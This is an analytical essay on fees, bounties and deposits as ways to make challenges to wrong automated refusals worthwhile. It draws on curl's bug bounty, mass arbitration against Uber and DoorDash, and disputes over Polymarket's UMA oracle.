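Since the change, claims companies and other paid representatives get ten free cases a year and then pay £250 for each one. They get £175 back if the complaint succeeds. If it fails, the firm complained about pays £475 instead of £650. Individuals still file for free, as do friends, relatives and charities who help them.

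| Result of a represented complaint | Representative pays | Firm pays | Ombudsman receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer wins | £75 | £650 | £725 |
| Firm wins | £250 | £475 | £725 |

The ombudsman gets the same amount either way, so it has no financial reason to prefer either result. But each side now pays £175 more if it loses. Under Appeals Centre Europe's original plan, the difference was €5.

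In the example of the 1,000 refusals, suppose a claims company keeps a quarter of whatever it recovers and has used up its free cases. A wrongly refused £2,000 claim brings it £400 on average and costs £110 in fees, so it takes the case. A rightly refused one brings £50 and costs £232.50, so the company turns down the 450 weak large claims. The fee also makes all the £200 claims unprofitable, because the company's share of a win is only £50. The 50 people with good small claims lose their representative, but they can still file free by themselves, unlike the workers who faced the tribunal fees.

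Representatives brought far fewer cases in the months after the charge began. Some had probably filed early to avoid it, so the initial drop was larger than the charge's lasting effect.

### When the company's fees became a weapon

Many US companies require customers and workers to take disputes to private arbitrators instead of court, and forbid class actions. Courts were reluctant to enforce these clauses if arbitration cost people too much, so the companies agreed to pay most of the fees, which cost them little as long as few people filed.

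Law firms then began to file thousands of individual claims at once. In 2018 about 12,500 Uber drivers demanded arbitration over whether Uber should have treated them as employees. Uber owed a $1,500 fee for each claim, almost $19 million, before any arbitrator had looked at a case. When Uber went public in 2019, it expected to pay at least $146 million to settle with most of some 60,000 drivers.

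Couriers for DoorDash, a food delivery company, filed similar claims with the American Arbitration Association, which charged the company $1,900 per claim. DoorDash refused to pay. Its contracts banned class actions, but it now preferred a class settlement. In February 2020 Judge William Alsup called this "hypocrisy" and ordered DoorDash to arbitrate with 5,010 couriers, which meant about $9.5 million in filing fees.

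Mass arbitration made it practical for people to pursue small claims. No courier would have hired a lawyer for one case, but a firm that prepared thousands could spread its costs and cover the couriers' filing fees. The company also had to take small claims seriously for the first time. Amazon dropped its arbitration clause in 2021 after customers filed about 75,000 claims.

But the pressure came from the number of claimants, not the strength of their cases. Suppose a law firm signed up all 1,000 people in the running example and the agency had to pay £1,900 for each. Its bill would be £1.9 million, although it owes only £110,000 to the 100 people it wrongly refused. It would gladly settle every claim for £1,000, and nine tenths of that money would go to people it had rightly refused. A firm that signed up only the 100 people with good cases would have a tenth of the bargaining power.

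Companies and arbitration providers therefore rewrote the rules. Since January 2024, the American Arbitration Association has charged a company $8,125 to open a mass consumer case, however many people file, and lawyers have to confirm that the information in their claims is correct. Before larger fees are due, an arbitrator can settle disputes about whether claims meet the filing requirements. For a group the size of DoorDash's couriers, the initial fee would be less than $2 a person.

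Some companies went further and wrote contracts under which arbitrators hear a few test cases while everyone else waits. In 2024 a federal appeals court refused to enforce the ticket seller Live Nation's version, partly because the results of the test cases would bind people who had no say in them. The flat opening fee is easier to defend, since registering thousands of identical claims does not cost thousands of times as much as registering one. But it removes most of the pressure that made companies settle both valid and weak claims.

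### Making the bill depend on who was right

The table uses the 1,000 refusals to show how different charges change what an agency gains by refusing. It assumes that everyone contests for free, and that reviewers still reverse 80 per cent of the wrong refusals and 10 per cent of the right ones. Each figure is the average cost of a refusal to the agency, including the claims it ends up paying. The agency gains by refusing whenever that figure is lower than the claim.

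| Charge on the agency | Wrongly refuse £200 | Rightly refuse £200 | Wrongly refuse £2,000 | Rightly refuse £2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | £160 | £20 | £1,600 | £200 |
| £100 per case, agency ignores the rulings | £100 | £100 | £100 | £100 |
| £100 per case, rulings binding | £260 | £120 | £1,700 | £300 |
| £450 per case, rulings binding | £610 | £470 | £2,050 | £650 |
| £600 only if the agency loses, rulings binding | £640 | £80 | £2,080 | £260 |

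If the agency can ignore the rulings, a wrong refusal costs it as little as a right one, and refusing everybody is cheapest. Binding rulings and a £100 charge protect people with small claims, because wrongly refusing £200 now costs the agency more than paying it, but they do not protect people with large claims. Raising the charge to £450 protects them too, but the agency then loses money even when it rightly refuses £200, so it would save money by paying everyone with a small claim. Holznagel fears that platforms will make the same choice.

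A charge that the agency pays only when it loses avoids both problems. At £600, refusing a claim costs the agency more than paying it if the refusal is wrong, and less if the refusal is right. But reviewers who kept the £600 would earn money only by ruling against the agency. The DSA avoids that bias by charging platforms whether they win or lose, although this hardly rewards accuracy. The agency could instead pay reviewers £100 in every case and, when it loses, pay the £600 into a public fund. Rightly refusing a £200 claim would then cost the agency £180, so the refusal would still be worth defending.

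The charge also has to rise as fewer people contest refusals. If only half of them do, it must exceed £3,000 to make every wrong refusal of a £2,000 claim a loss for the agency. If people contested only 11.5 per cent of refusals, as patients in Medicare Advantage do, it would have to be almost £20,000. At that level the agency would again do better to pay small claims that it could rightly refuse, because even rare mistakes by the reviewers would be very expensive.

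## Rewards for finding errors: bug bounties

A fund that took £600 from the agency for every case the agency lost could pass some of that money to whoever found the mistake. Software companies already do something similar through *bug bounties*, which pay outsiders who report real faults in their products, usually security holes. With a bounty, the person who files a challenge can earn money instead of paying a fee. This resembles Shavell's reward for a successful appeal, but anyone who finds the fault can claim it, whether or not the fault has harmed them.

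### From a report to a payment

The project behind curl, a free data-transfer program that runs in phones, cars and servers worldwide, offered a bounty for security faults from April 2019 to January 2026. It paid from $500 for a minor fault to $10,000 for a critical one, according to Brockmeier (2026) in *Open source security in spite of AI*.

Reporters sent their findings through HackerOne, a platform that hosts bug bounty programmes. Such platforms typically handle payments and act as a point of contact when the two sides disagree (Laszka, Zhao and colleagues, 2018). The curl security team then carried out *triage*, checking whether the fault was real, whether it affected security and how serious it was. If the fault passed, the team fixed it and published a description, and the reporter received the money. Reporters received nothing for bugs that didn't affect security, though these could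 still be worth fixing.

Six years into the curl bug bounty, curl's founder, Daniel Stenberg, wrote that 78 of 520 reports had identified a security fault, 104 an ordinary bug and 338 neither.

A rejected reporter lost only the time spent on the report, but the team lost far more. Stenberg (2025) wrote in *Death by a thousand slops* that each report took three or four people between half an hour and three hours each, or 1.5 to 12 hours of work in total. If one report in six is genuine, the team spends 7.5 to 60 hours on the other five for every security fault it finds. If one in twenty is genuine, it spends 28.5 to 228 hours. Reports without a *reproducer*, a short program that triggers the fault on demand, take even longer because the team needs one and has to write it, as Stenberg points out in advice to reporters.

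### How rewards and newcomers drive discovery

An organisation pays these costs in the hope that a crowd will find what its own staff missed. Maillart, Zhao and colleagues (2016) tested this on 35 public HackerOne programmes in *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?*. The number of rewarded discoveries rose in proportion to the number of researchers raised to the power 1.1, so a programme with twice as many researchers had about 2.1 times as many discoveries.

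An individual researcher's rewards grew with each later find in the same programme, but the chance of making one fell faster, so the expected payoff from a tenth find was only about a third of that from the first. Researchers did better by moving to other programmes. For each new programme launched in a month, the existing ones received about one report fewer. A typical programme also produced about 40 per cent as many discoveries in its tenth week as in its first.

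Maillart and colleagues explain this by differences in people's skills and habits. Once someone has found the faults their skills allow them to find, more hours help little, while a newcomer may notice something else at once. In an experiment by Edmundson and colleagues, 30 people reviewed a small web application with seven security faults. Nobody found all seven, but a random half of the group would together have found them all about 95 per cent of the time.

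The HackerOne figures do not prove that new researchers lead to more discoveries, since a famous product may attract more researchers and also contain more faults. The figures also count only rewarded reports, and a programme that doubles its number of researchers may receive many more invalid reports.

Larger rewards seem to matter less than larger crowds. Sridhar and Ng studied more than 3,800 months of HackerOne programme data and found that the number of reports responded only weakly to the size of the bounty. They concluded that researchers work mainly for reasons other than money. Oyama, Kamba and Ota (2026), in *Bug Bounty Programs in the AI Era*, point out that those data end before AI tools changed the work. Individual experts matter too. Curl's first 69 payments went to 27 people, and one of them, Harry Sintonen, earned 25 (Stenberg, *curl bug-bounty stats*).

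### Why free reports are often wrong

On the bug-bounty platform Bugcrowd, 34.5 per cent of reports to public programmes between 2013 and mid-2015 were invalid. On HackerOne, the share was 54 per cent before the platform took measures against invalid reports. *Banishing Misaligned Incentives for Validating Reports in Bug-Bounty Platforms* (Laszka, Zhao and Grossklags, 2016) traces the problem to how bounty programmes pay.

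In their model, a researcher can spend time looking for possible faults and more time checking whether they are real. The organisation pays for each valid report and does not penalise invalid ones. The researcher's best plan is therefore to send everything unchecked, since a real fault earns the bounty whether or not the researcher checked it. A bigger bounty does not change this, because it only makes people search for longer, which produces more reports of both kinds.

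Platforms have responded by restricting who may report and how often. An *accuracy threshold* admits only people whose earlier reports were valid often enough, and a *rate limit* caps the number of reports per person. HackerOne credited these two measures with cutting its invalid share to about 25 per cent. Laszka and colleagues propose paying for accuracy instead. The organisation could add a bonus for accurate reporters, or raise the bounty and deduct something for every invalid report. With a deduction, a researcher starts to check finds if:

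deduction × share of finds that are invalid × finds checked per hour > value of an hour

Suppose four in five suspected errors are false, and a researcher whose time is worth $40 an hour can check two an hour. Each check takes $20 of the researcher's time and avoids a deduction four times in five, so the deduction for a false report has to exceed $25 to make checking worthwhile. Researchers check the easiest cases first and stop when the time to check the next one is worth more than the deduction they can expect to avoid.

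Laszka and colleagues compared the measures in a numerical example. The table shows how much the organisation gains from each measure at its best level, compared with having no measure.

| Measure | All researchers equally good at checking | Some much worse at checking than others |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy threshold | 70% | 31% |
| Rate limit | 55% | 13% |
| Deduction for invalid reports | 69% | 52% |

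The deduction does best in a mixed group because each person can decide how much checking is worthwhile, while a threshold holds everyone to the same standard. A rate limit that is slightly too strict can leave the organisation worse off than no limit. These figures come from invented values, so they show how the measures differ, not how much a real programme would gain. If the bounty is too low, all three measures drive researchers away.

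The same reasoning applies to the 1,000 refusals. Suppose the agency pays £50 to any outsider whose report leads reviewers to reverse a refusal, and a claims firm has the files of all 1,000 people. Each report costs the firm £1 to send. If it reports all 1,000 refusals without reading the files, reviewers reverse 170, and the firm receives £8,500 after spending £1,000. The agency spends £100,000 reviewing the reports.

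Now suppose the agency deducts £10 for every failed report. Sending everything would lose the firm £800. If the firm can check a file for £3 and tell whether the refusal was wrong, it checks all 1,000, reports only the 100 wrong refusals and makes £700. The reviewers still correct 80 errors, but they hear 100 cases instead of 1,000 and make no wrong approvals. If a check cost £4, the firm would lose money and give up unless the agency offered a larger reward.

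### Why curl stopped paying

AI chatbots made convincing bug reports as easy to write as appeal letters, even for people who had found nothing. In May 2025 someone sent curl a detailed report of an attack with output from a debugging tool, but the output was fake and the function described in the report did not exist. Brockmeier reports that Stenberg wasted far too much time on the report.

In earlier years, more than 15 per cent of reports to Stenberg's team were confirmed as security faults, but in 2025 fewer than 5 per cent were. By mid-2025, only about a fifth of that year's reports were obviously invented by AI, but Stenberg suspected AI was behind many of the other bad ones. In one sixteen-hour stretch in January 2026, the team received seven reports, some of which described real bugs but none a security fault, according to Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] January 16, 2026*.

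The usual defences, reputation scores and bans, failed because people could open a new account the next week. Stenberg added a form that asked reporters whether they had used AI, but after three or four reports people stopped admitting it. He also ridiculed the worst reports in public, which helped a little. The top reward gave people a reason to exaggerate, which Stenberg thought was why they labelled every report critical.

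The curl project ended its bug bounty on 31 January 2026, after paying more than $100,000 for 87 confirmed faults. Its documentation now says that a bounty gives people "too strong incentives" to invent problems (quoted in TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop*).

| Period | Reward | Reports to curl | Share confirmed as security faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| First six years, to April 2025 | Yes | 520, or fewer than two a week | 15% |
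| First half of 2025 | Yes | About two a week | About 5% |
| April 2026 | No | About double the 2025 rate | 15 to 16% |

Better AI tools are a likelier cause of the improvement shown in the table than the end of rewards. Reports dried up in February and were much better when they returned, but the project had also moved its reporting from HackerOne to GitHub, a site for sharing code, and it moved back on 1 March. *High-Quality Chaos* (Stenberg, 2026) lists more than two dozen other software projects whose maintainers had noticed the same rise in good AI-assisted reports. An audience member at one of Stenberg's talks described a 600 per cent increase in reports to a project that had never paid for any. Rewards do not fully explain the earlier flood of reports either, because the projects behind Ruby, Node and Rails also paid and saw no meaningful rise.

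### When the reports are good

By May 2026 curl was receiving more than one report a day, four to five times the rate of 2024 (Stenberg). Almost all involved AI, and reports of invented faults had practically disappeared. AI tools could by then write working code to reproduce a fault, which used to be among the hardest parts of reporting one.

AI models remained poor at telling a security fault from an ordinary bug. An analysis of curl with Mythos, an Anthropic model, listed five "confirmed" security faults, but the project's review confirmed only one (Stenberg (2026), in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*). A security engineer from Trail of Bits spent a week on the code, presumably with OpenAI's models, and reported 22 issues, of which the project treated one as a security fault (Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] June 12, 2026*).

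In November 2026 a free Anthropic scanning service sent curl 45 reports of security faults at once. The team confirmed five, classed 36 as ordinary bugs and dismissed the other four, one of which proposed a change that would have created the hole it warned about. By the project's usual measure only 11 per cent of the reports were right, but 41 of the 45 identified a real problem. Anthropic's scanner had also found one of the worst curl faults in years, which the project fixed in a hurried release (Stenberg).

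Good reports take maintainers more work than bad ones, because the team has to verify the fault, repair it, find out when it first appeared and write a public notice. Stenberg said the maintainers were at the limit of what they could manage, and from 26 October 2026 the project began handling all but the most serious faults in public so that others could help. When faults take little work to find and a lot to repair, the reward should go to repairing them.

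A benefits agency could have the same problem. If AI tools helped outsiders identify all 100 wrong refusals, and each file needed a proper review, the agency would need more reviewers before it needed more reports. The agency would also be unwise to count on free help. Companies and researchers test curl because billions of devices depend on it and finding a flaw brings recognition, but few people would build a reputation by finding errors in housing benefit decisions.

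### Charging people who report

Stenberg considered charging for reports and decided against it. International payments and refunds would make more work, he thought, and a fee would stop some people with genuine findings. Programmes that deal in digital currency, whose reporters usually have the means to pay already, have been more willing to charge:

- Cantina takes a deposit for some bounties, $100 in its own example. It returns the money for valid reports and honest mistakes, but keeps it for spam, careless AI reports and exaggerated claims.
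- Code4rena's *Bounties* sets a deposit of 25 USDC, a digital currency worth about a dollar a unit, and demands a working demonstration.
- HackenProof lets each organisation set a fee, and refunds it if the report earns a bounty or duplicates a valid one.
- Ethereum, the blockchain network, makes reporters destroy a sum of digital money before they can submit. It gives no refunds.

HackenProof's rule is closest to the deduction in Laszka and colleagues' model, because people lose money for honest mistakes and so have a reason to check their reports. Cantina's rule protects honest reporters, but somebody has to judge whether a bad report was careless or merely wrong. Ethereum's rule charges people whether they are right or wrong, as the tribunal fees do. Its advantage over those fees is that nobody receives the money, so nobody profits from rejecting a report.

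Other programmes restrict reports without taking money, and Oyama and colleagues list several of their rules. Immunefi limits newcomers to one report a day until they have earned a payment, and the Node.js project turns away people with no track record. Bugcrowd, whose queue had grown by 334 per cent in three weeks, permanently bans people who submit low-effort reports in bulk. GitHub now requires a working demonstration of each bug.

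These rules have a drawback that the organisation may not notice. Oyama and colleagues model a race in which honest researchers and attackers look for the same faults. Attackers never file reports, so stricter rules deter only the honest researchers. In their main example, tighter rules cut the number of expert researchers from about 26 to 9. When reviewing reports cost nothing, the organisation's total costs rose by 9 per cent, because attackers reached more faults first. When reviewing was expensive enough, the saving on reviews outweighed the damage. The remaining researchers succeeded more often, so anyone judging the rules by success rates alone would have thought they were working.

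The model leaves out worthless reports, which are the main reason for the rules, so it understates the benefit of the rules. It also assumes the organisation does not adjust its bounty. If it does, tighter rules never help in the main example, since the organisation could reduce the number of researchers by offering less.

Demands for proof can also exclude people who are right. The security company GitGuardian reported secret keys that had leaked online, and reviewers closed some of the reports without payment because GitGuardian had not shown that the keys could do harm, which would have required using them to break in. Someone who suspects that an agency's software misapplies the law can face the same problem if the only proof is in files they have no right to open.

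### Paying outsiders to find wrong decisions

In the summer of 2021 Twitter offered a bounty for finding unfair results instead of security holes. Its software cropped photos for previews by predicting where people would look, and users had complained that it favoured white faces. Twitter published the model, the code and a scoring guide for entries, and offered prizes of up to $3,500 at DEF CON, a hackers' conference. The winner, Bogdan Kulynych, generated artificial faces, altered them step by step, and found that the model gave higher scores to faces that looked slimmer, younger and lighter-skinned. Another prize went to an entry that compared captions in English and Arabic and found that the model favoured the Latin script.

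Entrants did not need to have lost anything themselves. A person whose photo Twitter cropped badly would have seen only one odd preview, but Kulynych could produce hundreds of faces and show a pattern, which is a great advantage when one fault affects many people. The contest had a few fixed prizes, so extra entries could not increase the amount Twitter paid out.

But other systems would lack much of what made the contest easy. Anyone could run Twitter's model, as anyone can download curl. A benefits agency cannot publish its claimants' files, and it may not own the software it uses. It could instead let outsiders submit invented claims and see the results. If the income limit is £1,200 and the system refuses an invented claimant who earns £1,100, the claim works as a reproducer, and the refusal can be checked against the law. This would also show cheats which false claims succeed, so the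 agency would have to limit the number of tests or admit only people it could identify, such as welfare advisers.

Invented claims help less where the right answer is a matter of judgement, as when an insurer decides how many more days of nursing a patient needs, than where a fixed rule such as an income limit settles it. Reviewers disagree even about computer security, where the standards are much firmer. *From Reviewers' Lens* (2025), which examined 9,942 published reports to 316 programmes, found that nearly identical reports could receive different verdicts and that reporters with better reputations did slightly better. An unknown claimant reporting an unfair refusal might face the same disadvantage.

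*An Algorithmic Framework for Bias Bounties* (Globus-Harris, Kearns and Roth, 2022) proposes a test that a computer can apply. A reporter names a group of people and submits a rule that predicts results for that group better than the operator's model does. The operator tests both on data the reporter has not seen. If the new rule reduces errors by enough, the operator accepts it and uses it for that group. Checking a wrong report takes little more than computing time. Each accepted report has to remove a minimum number of errors, which limits the number of payments.

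In the running example, the agency makes 150 errors in 5,000 decisions, or 3 per cent. If a single coding fault causes the 50 wrong £200 refusals, a report that corrects it reduces the error rate to 2 per cent. If each report must reduce the error rate by at least half a percentage point, the agency would accept at most six. This test needs decisions whose right answers everybody accepts, and these are hard to obtain. A lender never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid, and the agency would have to pay careful reviewers to establish who was entitled to what.

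Money is another obstacle, which a bounty can reduce. Suppose the agency offers £1,000 for proof of any fault that affects at least ten people. A welfare adviser who has seen the same odd refusal in several clients' letters thinks £300 worth of work would give her an even chance of proving a fault. Her expected reward is £500, more than the work would cost, so she tries. If she proves the coding fault behind the 50 wrong £200 refusals, her one report could recover £10,000.

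The agency, however, would lose £11,000. A software company pays for reports because an undiscovered security flaw could cost it far more than the bounty, but an agency saves money as long as nobody finds its wrong refusals. Left to itself, it would rather pay for reports of wrong approvals, much as Medicare's contractors already earn a share of the cost of treatment they refuse to cover. A bounty for wrong refusals would therefore need money from outside the agency's control and an independent body to judge the reports. The agency would also have to reopen every affected file, because otherwise it could fix the software for future claimants and keep the £10,000.

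## Deposits and bonds: lessons from oracle disputes

Some bug bounty programmes take a deposit from anyone who reports a fault, but not from the organisation behind the faulty software. Blockchain *oracles* take deposits from both sides of a dispute. An oracle is a service that reports outside facts, such as who won an election, to a program that pays out based on them. The program runs on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers keep jointly, and cannot check these facts itself. People who have bet on the result may have a reason to lie about it.

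Polymarket is a prediction market where people bet on elections, sports and wars by buying shares that pay $1 if the bet is right and nothing if it is wrong. Its international platform relies on an oracle called UMA. The bets and votes are on public blockchains, so outsiders can study oracle disputes far more closely than appeals inside an insurer or a benefits agency.

### From a proposed answer to a vote

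UMA's oracle is *optimistic*, which means that it accepts an answer unless somebody objects. Polymarket's *Resolution* and UMA's own documentation set out the steps:

1. Once the event is over, someone proposes an answer and puts down a bond, typically $750.
2. Anyone then has two hours to dispute the answer by putting down the same sum. If nobody does, the program pays out on that answer, and the proposer gets the bond back plus a reward.
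3. If someone does dispute it, somebody has to make a new proposal. The question goes to a vote only if someone disputes the second proposal too.
4. The voters are people who hold UMA's digital currency and have *staked* it, which means locking it up as security. After a day or two of public argument they vote in secret and then reveal their votes. An answer needs the support of 65 per cent of the staked currency.
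5. The side that wins the vote gets its bond back and half of the other side's. Voters who chose the losing answer, or did not vote, lose part of their stake to those who chose the winning one.

The reward for an undisputed proposal is $2, according to PolymarketGuide's *UMA Oracle*, a guide for traders. A proposer who risks $750 to earn $2 loses money on average if more than about one proposal in 376 is wrong and successfully disputed.

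An automated refusal is much like an undisputed proposal. The operator announces an answer, and the answer stands unless the person objects in time. Unlike a proposer, though, the operator puts down no bond.

### How likely a win has to be

Suppose a refused person has to put down a share k of the stake S, gets it back after winning and loses it otherwise. If p is the chance of winning, and we ignore the effort of filing, a challenge pays on average when:

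p × S > (1 − p) × k × S

The stake appears on both sides and cancels out, which leaves:

p > k ÷ (1 + k)

A deposit of 15 per cent therefore deters anyone whose chance of winning is below 0.15 ÷ 1.15, or 13 per cent, whether they are claiming £200 or £2,000. Among the 1,000 refusals in the example, the people whom the agency rightly refused have a 10 per cent chance of winning, so they don't file. The 100 whom it wrongly refused have an 80 per cent chance, so they all file, and reviewers correct 80 errors and make no wrong approvals. Counting the £10 of effort raises the threshold to 17 per cent for small claims and 13.5 per cent for large ones, but the same people file as long as they know whether their refusal was wrong.

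To the person filing, this is the same as a refundable fee that rises with the stake. It costs the 100 people £3,300, compared with £22,000 for the non-refundable fee of a fifth of the stake. All of it comes from the 20 people whose good cases the reviewers wrongly reject, which leaves them worse off than if they had never complained.

The table shows what happens at other levels, again ignoring effort.

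| Deposit, as a share of the stake | Chance of winning needed | Cases | Errors corrected | Wrong approvals | Cash needed for a £2,000 claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 1,000 | 80 | 90 | £100 |
| 15% | 13% | 100 | 80 | 0 | £300 |
| 100% | 50% | 100 | 80 | 0 | £2,000 |
| 500% | 83% | 0 | 0 | 0 | £10,000 |

Any deposit between about 11 and 400 per cent of the stake sorts these people perfectly, so the deposit need not be far above 11 per cent unless people overrate their chances. Only a deposit of at least 100 per cent would deter someone whom the agency rightly refused but who thinks they have an even chance of winning.

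On Polymarket, the winner of a dispute takes half of the loser's bond. A disputer who has no bet on the question stands to gain $375 or lose $750, so disputing is worthwhile only if they have more than a two-in-three chance of being right. If an agency had to match a refused person's 15 per cent deposit on the same terms, the chance of success that person would need for an appeal to be worthwhile would fall only from 13 to 12 per cent, because they stand to gain far more from their claim than from the agency's bond.

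### Larger bonds and poorer challengers

A bond is also supposed to discourage people from proposing false answers. If a false answer would earn the proposer G and the bond is B, lying pays unless the chance of losing a dispute is at least:

G ÷ (G + B)

With $10,000 to gain and a bond of $750, lying is unprofitable only if the chance of a challenge is above 93 per cent. A $10,000 bond would lower that threshold to 50 per cent. But a disputer has to match the bond. Someone with a $1,000 bet can probably find $750 to defend it, and probably cannot find $10,000. If so few people can afford to dispute that the chance of a challenge falls below 50 per cent, the larger bond protects the market less than the smaller one.

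Reality.eth, another oracle, lets the bond grow during the dispute instead. Anyone who thinks an answer is wrong can replace it by putting down twice the previous bond, and each new answer restarts a countdown. When the countdown ends, the last person to answer collects the money, according to Kleros's documentation. Most questions therefore need only a small bond, and bonds become large only when people really disagree.

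The weakness is that the richer side can outlast the other. Suppose two people disagree and take turns doubling the bond, starting at $10. The first puts down $10, $40, $160 and $640, and the second puts down $20, $80, $320 and $1,280. If the first person started with $1,000, they can't afford to answer again, and the second wins after putting down $1,700 in total, whether or not their answer is true.

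Reality.eth protects against this by letting anyone pay to send the question to an outside arbitrator at any point. One such arbitrator, Kleros, puts disputes to juries of people who have staked its own currency. A challenger who is right then needs only enough money to reach the jury, so the arbitration fee and the quality of the jury matter more than the size of the bonds.

### How often anyone disputes an answer

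Disputes on UMA are rare. UMA has said that 2 per cent of proposals are disputed, and Kota (2026), in *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution*, gives about 1.5 per cent. Far fewer questions reach a vote, because a first dispute leads only to a new proposal. Devor (2026), in *Polymarket’s Most Contentious Debates Are Being Decided by Anonymous Crypto Votes*, quotes Polymarket's own figure of 0.21 per cent of markets over twelve months.

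Many of these disputes are about timing. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Oracle Is Not Enough*, sorted 3,323 UMA votes and found that 54 per cent ended in the verdict "too early", meaning the proposer had answered before the rules allowed. Another 25 per cent ended in "Yes" and 19 per cent in "No". UMA estimates that people challenge only about 0.4 per cent of proposals on their substance.

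UMA presents this figure as proof that the oracle finds the truth, but, like an insurer's low appeal rate, it leaves out wrong answers that nobody disputed. In one baseball market in 2025, the program paid out on the wrong team. UMA blamed a technical glitch and the lack of a dispute, and promised refunds, according to CryptoSlate's *Polymarket $10k bet on NASCAR race turns to $60k dispute following Zelensky*.

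### Why watchers stop checking

An optimistic oracle depends on people who check answers during the two-hour window. Checking takes time and earns money only if the answer is wrong. The more reliable the answers are, the less it pays to check them, and once nobody checks, unreliable answers go through. Blockchain researchers call this the *verifier's dilemma*.

On Polymarket, the expected reward for checking an answer falls quickly as errors become rarer. A successful disputer earns $375. If one answer in seven is wrong, a check brings in about $53 on average. If 0.4 per cent are wrong, it brings in $1.50, and only if the watcher disputes before anyone else, since UMA allows one dispute per proposal. A watcher whose time for each check is worth $5 would stop checking long before errors became that rare. With such watchers, the error rate would tend to settle at around 1.3 per cent, where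 the expected reward just covers their time. A bond ten times as large would cut that to 0.13 per cent, but watchers would have to put down $7,500.

Bets reduce the problem, because a trader who stands to lose $5,000 to a false answer will check it without any reward. The risk is greatest in small markets, or when the people who would lose are asleep during those two hours.

A similar thing can happen to the employee who signs off an AI system's refusals. If 996 recommendations in 1,000 are right, reading each file carefully is tedious and rarely turns up an error, so the employee may well stop doing it. The operator could keep the employee alert by planting false recommendations at random and paying for each one found. Planting one error in every 100 Polymarket proposals would raise the average reward for checking a proposal by $3.75.

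Other oracles have tried to make checking nearly free. On Arbitrum, a blockchain network, every participating computer checks the published results by default, and only those who publish results have to put down a bond, according to its documentation. This works because a computer can repeat a calculation and compare the answers, which it cannot do with an assessment of somebody's spinal pain.

The dilemma barely affects people contesting their own refusals. Simon Pilbrow already knew whether he had come home from Vienna, so he did not need to be paid to check. The dilemma applies fully to wrong approvals and to faults that a person cannot detect from the letter.

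### Limits on who may propose

By mid-2025 the $750 bond was not keeping out careless proposers. According to PolymarketGuide's *The Proposer Whitelist*, about 40 accounts with good records had made 96 per cent of proposals over three months and had been right 99.7 per cent of the time, compared with 85.8 per cent for everyone else. If disputers caught all of these errors, the other accounts were losing an average of more than $100 per proposal. Perhaps they misread the rules, or had bets that made a quick payout worth the risk.

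In September 2025 Polymarket began restricting most of its markets to approved proposers, though anyone can still dispute an answer. UMA's *Managed Proposers Update* (2025) reports that wrong proposals fell by 59 per cent and disputes by 68 per cent in the first month. These falls are about what the earlier record implied, since unapproved proposers had made only 4 per cent of the proposals but roughly two thirds of the errors. UMA later relaxed the requirement for approval to five proposals with 95 per cent accuracy over six months, and by November the list had grown from 37 accounts to 177.

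Traders who opposed the change said the weak point was checking proposals, not making them, and that most approved accounts were bots (PolymarketGuide). The average earnings support their worry, since people earn about $1.13 for checking a proposal from an approved proposer, compared with $53 for one from anyone else. If UMA counts a proposal as wrong only when somebody has disputed it successfully, the reported fall also leaves out any errors that went undisputed because fewer people were checking.

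In oracle disputes, past accuracy identified reliable proposers better than money did. An agency that automates decisions could apply this lesson to hospitals or claims companies, but not to a person contesting a single refusal, who has no record.

### AI systems as proposers and watchers

UMA has tested the Optimistic Truth Bot, an AI system that proposes answers. One part sends each question to a suitable tool, such as a web search or a short program that fetches a sports score. Another part checks the result and rejects it if, for instance, market prices imply at least an 85 per cent chance of the opposite answer. The bot published its answers next to those of human proposers and risked no money.

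UMA's *AI Is Helping Us Find the Truth. Here's How* (2025) reports that its new AI proposer is right about 95 per cent of the time when early and ambiguous questions are excluded, and about 78 per cent of the time over all markets. UMA's first attempt, a year earlier, was right about 60 per cent of the time. With a $750 bond and a $2 reward, a proposer that is wrong 5 per cent of the time loses about $36 per proposal on average if disputers catch every error. It makes money only if they catch fewer than about one error in 19. A bond therefore keeps out unreliable AI systems only when people are checking their proposals. UMA says it has yet to answer the question of who will challenge AI proposals.

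Kota tested three AI models on 1,189 questions from Kalshi, a rival prediction market, giving each model the same search results. When the models answered separately, their combined answer was right 83.4 per cent of the time, one percentage point better than the best model alone. When they debated first, accuracy fell to about 76 per cent, because confident models that were wrong persuaded the others. All three agreed with high confidence on 47 per cent of the questions, and on those they were right 97.9 per cent of the time. Stronger models now exist, but the pattern suggests it would be sensible for AI to settle the easy questions and people to decide the rest.

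Proposing outcomes with AI models that are 97.9 per cent accurate would still lose about $14 per proposal under Polymarket's terms. A benefits agency using the same models would not face this loss, because it puts down no bond. It would wrongly refuse some people and leave it to them to object.

AI may do more good as a watcher, flagging suspect proposals for a person to check. Kota cites a cost of about half a cent per question for UMA's bot, at about 90 per cent accuracy. If 4 of 1,000 proposals were wrong, and the bot misjudged right and wrong answers equally often, it would flag about 103 proposals, of which fewer than 4 would be wrong. Disputing every flag would therefore lose a lot of money. But a person who spent $5 checking each flagged proposal would pay about $520 and earn about $1,350 in forfeited bonds. Without the bot, they would have to check all 1,000 for $5,000 and earn at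 most $1,500. Low-cost screening followed by a human check makes watching profitable again, and welfare advisers could use it to pick out refusal letters that deserve a closer look.

In another experiment, Wen, Zhou and Huang (2026, *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?*) gave AI models 259 disputed Polymarket questions and only the information available before the vote. The best model agreed with UMA's voters 89.6 per cent of the time. This figure doesn't measure accuracy, because the voters are sometimes wrong.

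### When the final judge is wrong

In March 2025, traders had bet about $7 million on whether Ukraine would agree to a minerals deal with the United States before April. No qualifying agreement existed, but somebody proposed "Yes", somebody else disputed it, and the voters upheld "Yes". Liu and colleagues treat this as a security failure because public evidence showed that the answer was premature. Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Polymarket suffers governance attack as whale manipulates Ukraine bet resolution; refuses refunds* reports that a large holder of UMA's currency cast many of the "Yes" votes and that Polymarket refused to refund the losers. Under the usual rules, a disputer who loses such a vote also loses the bond, even if the dispute was correct.

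UMA has raised the majority it requires from half to 65 per cent, and a vote that falls short goes to another round. The higher threshold makes it harder for one large holder to push a false answer through, but it also lets a holder with 36 per cent block a true answer.

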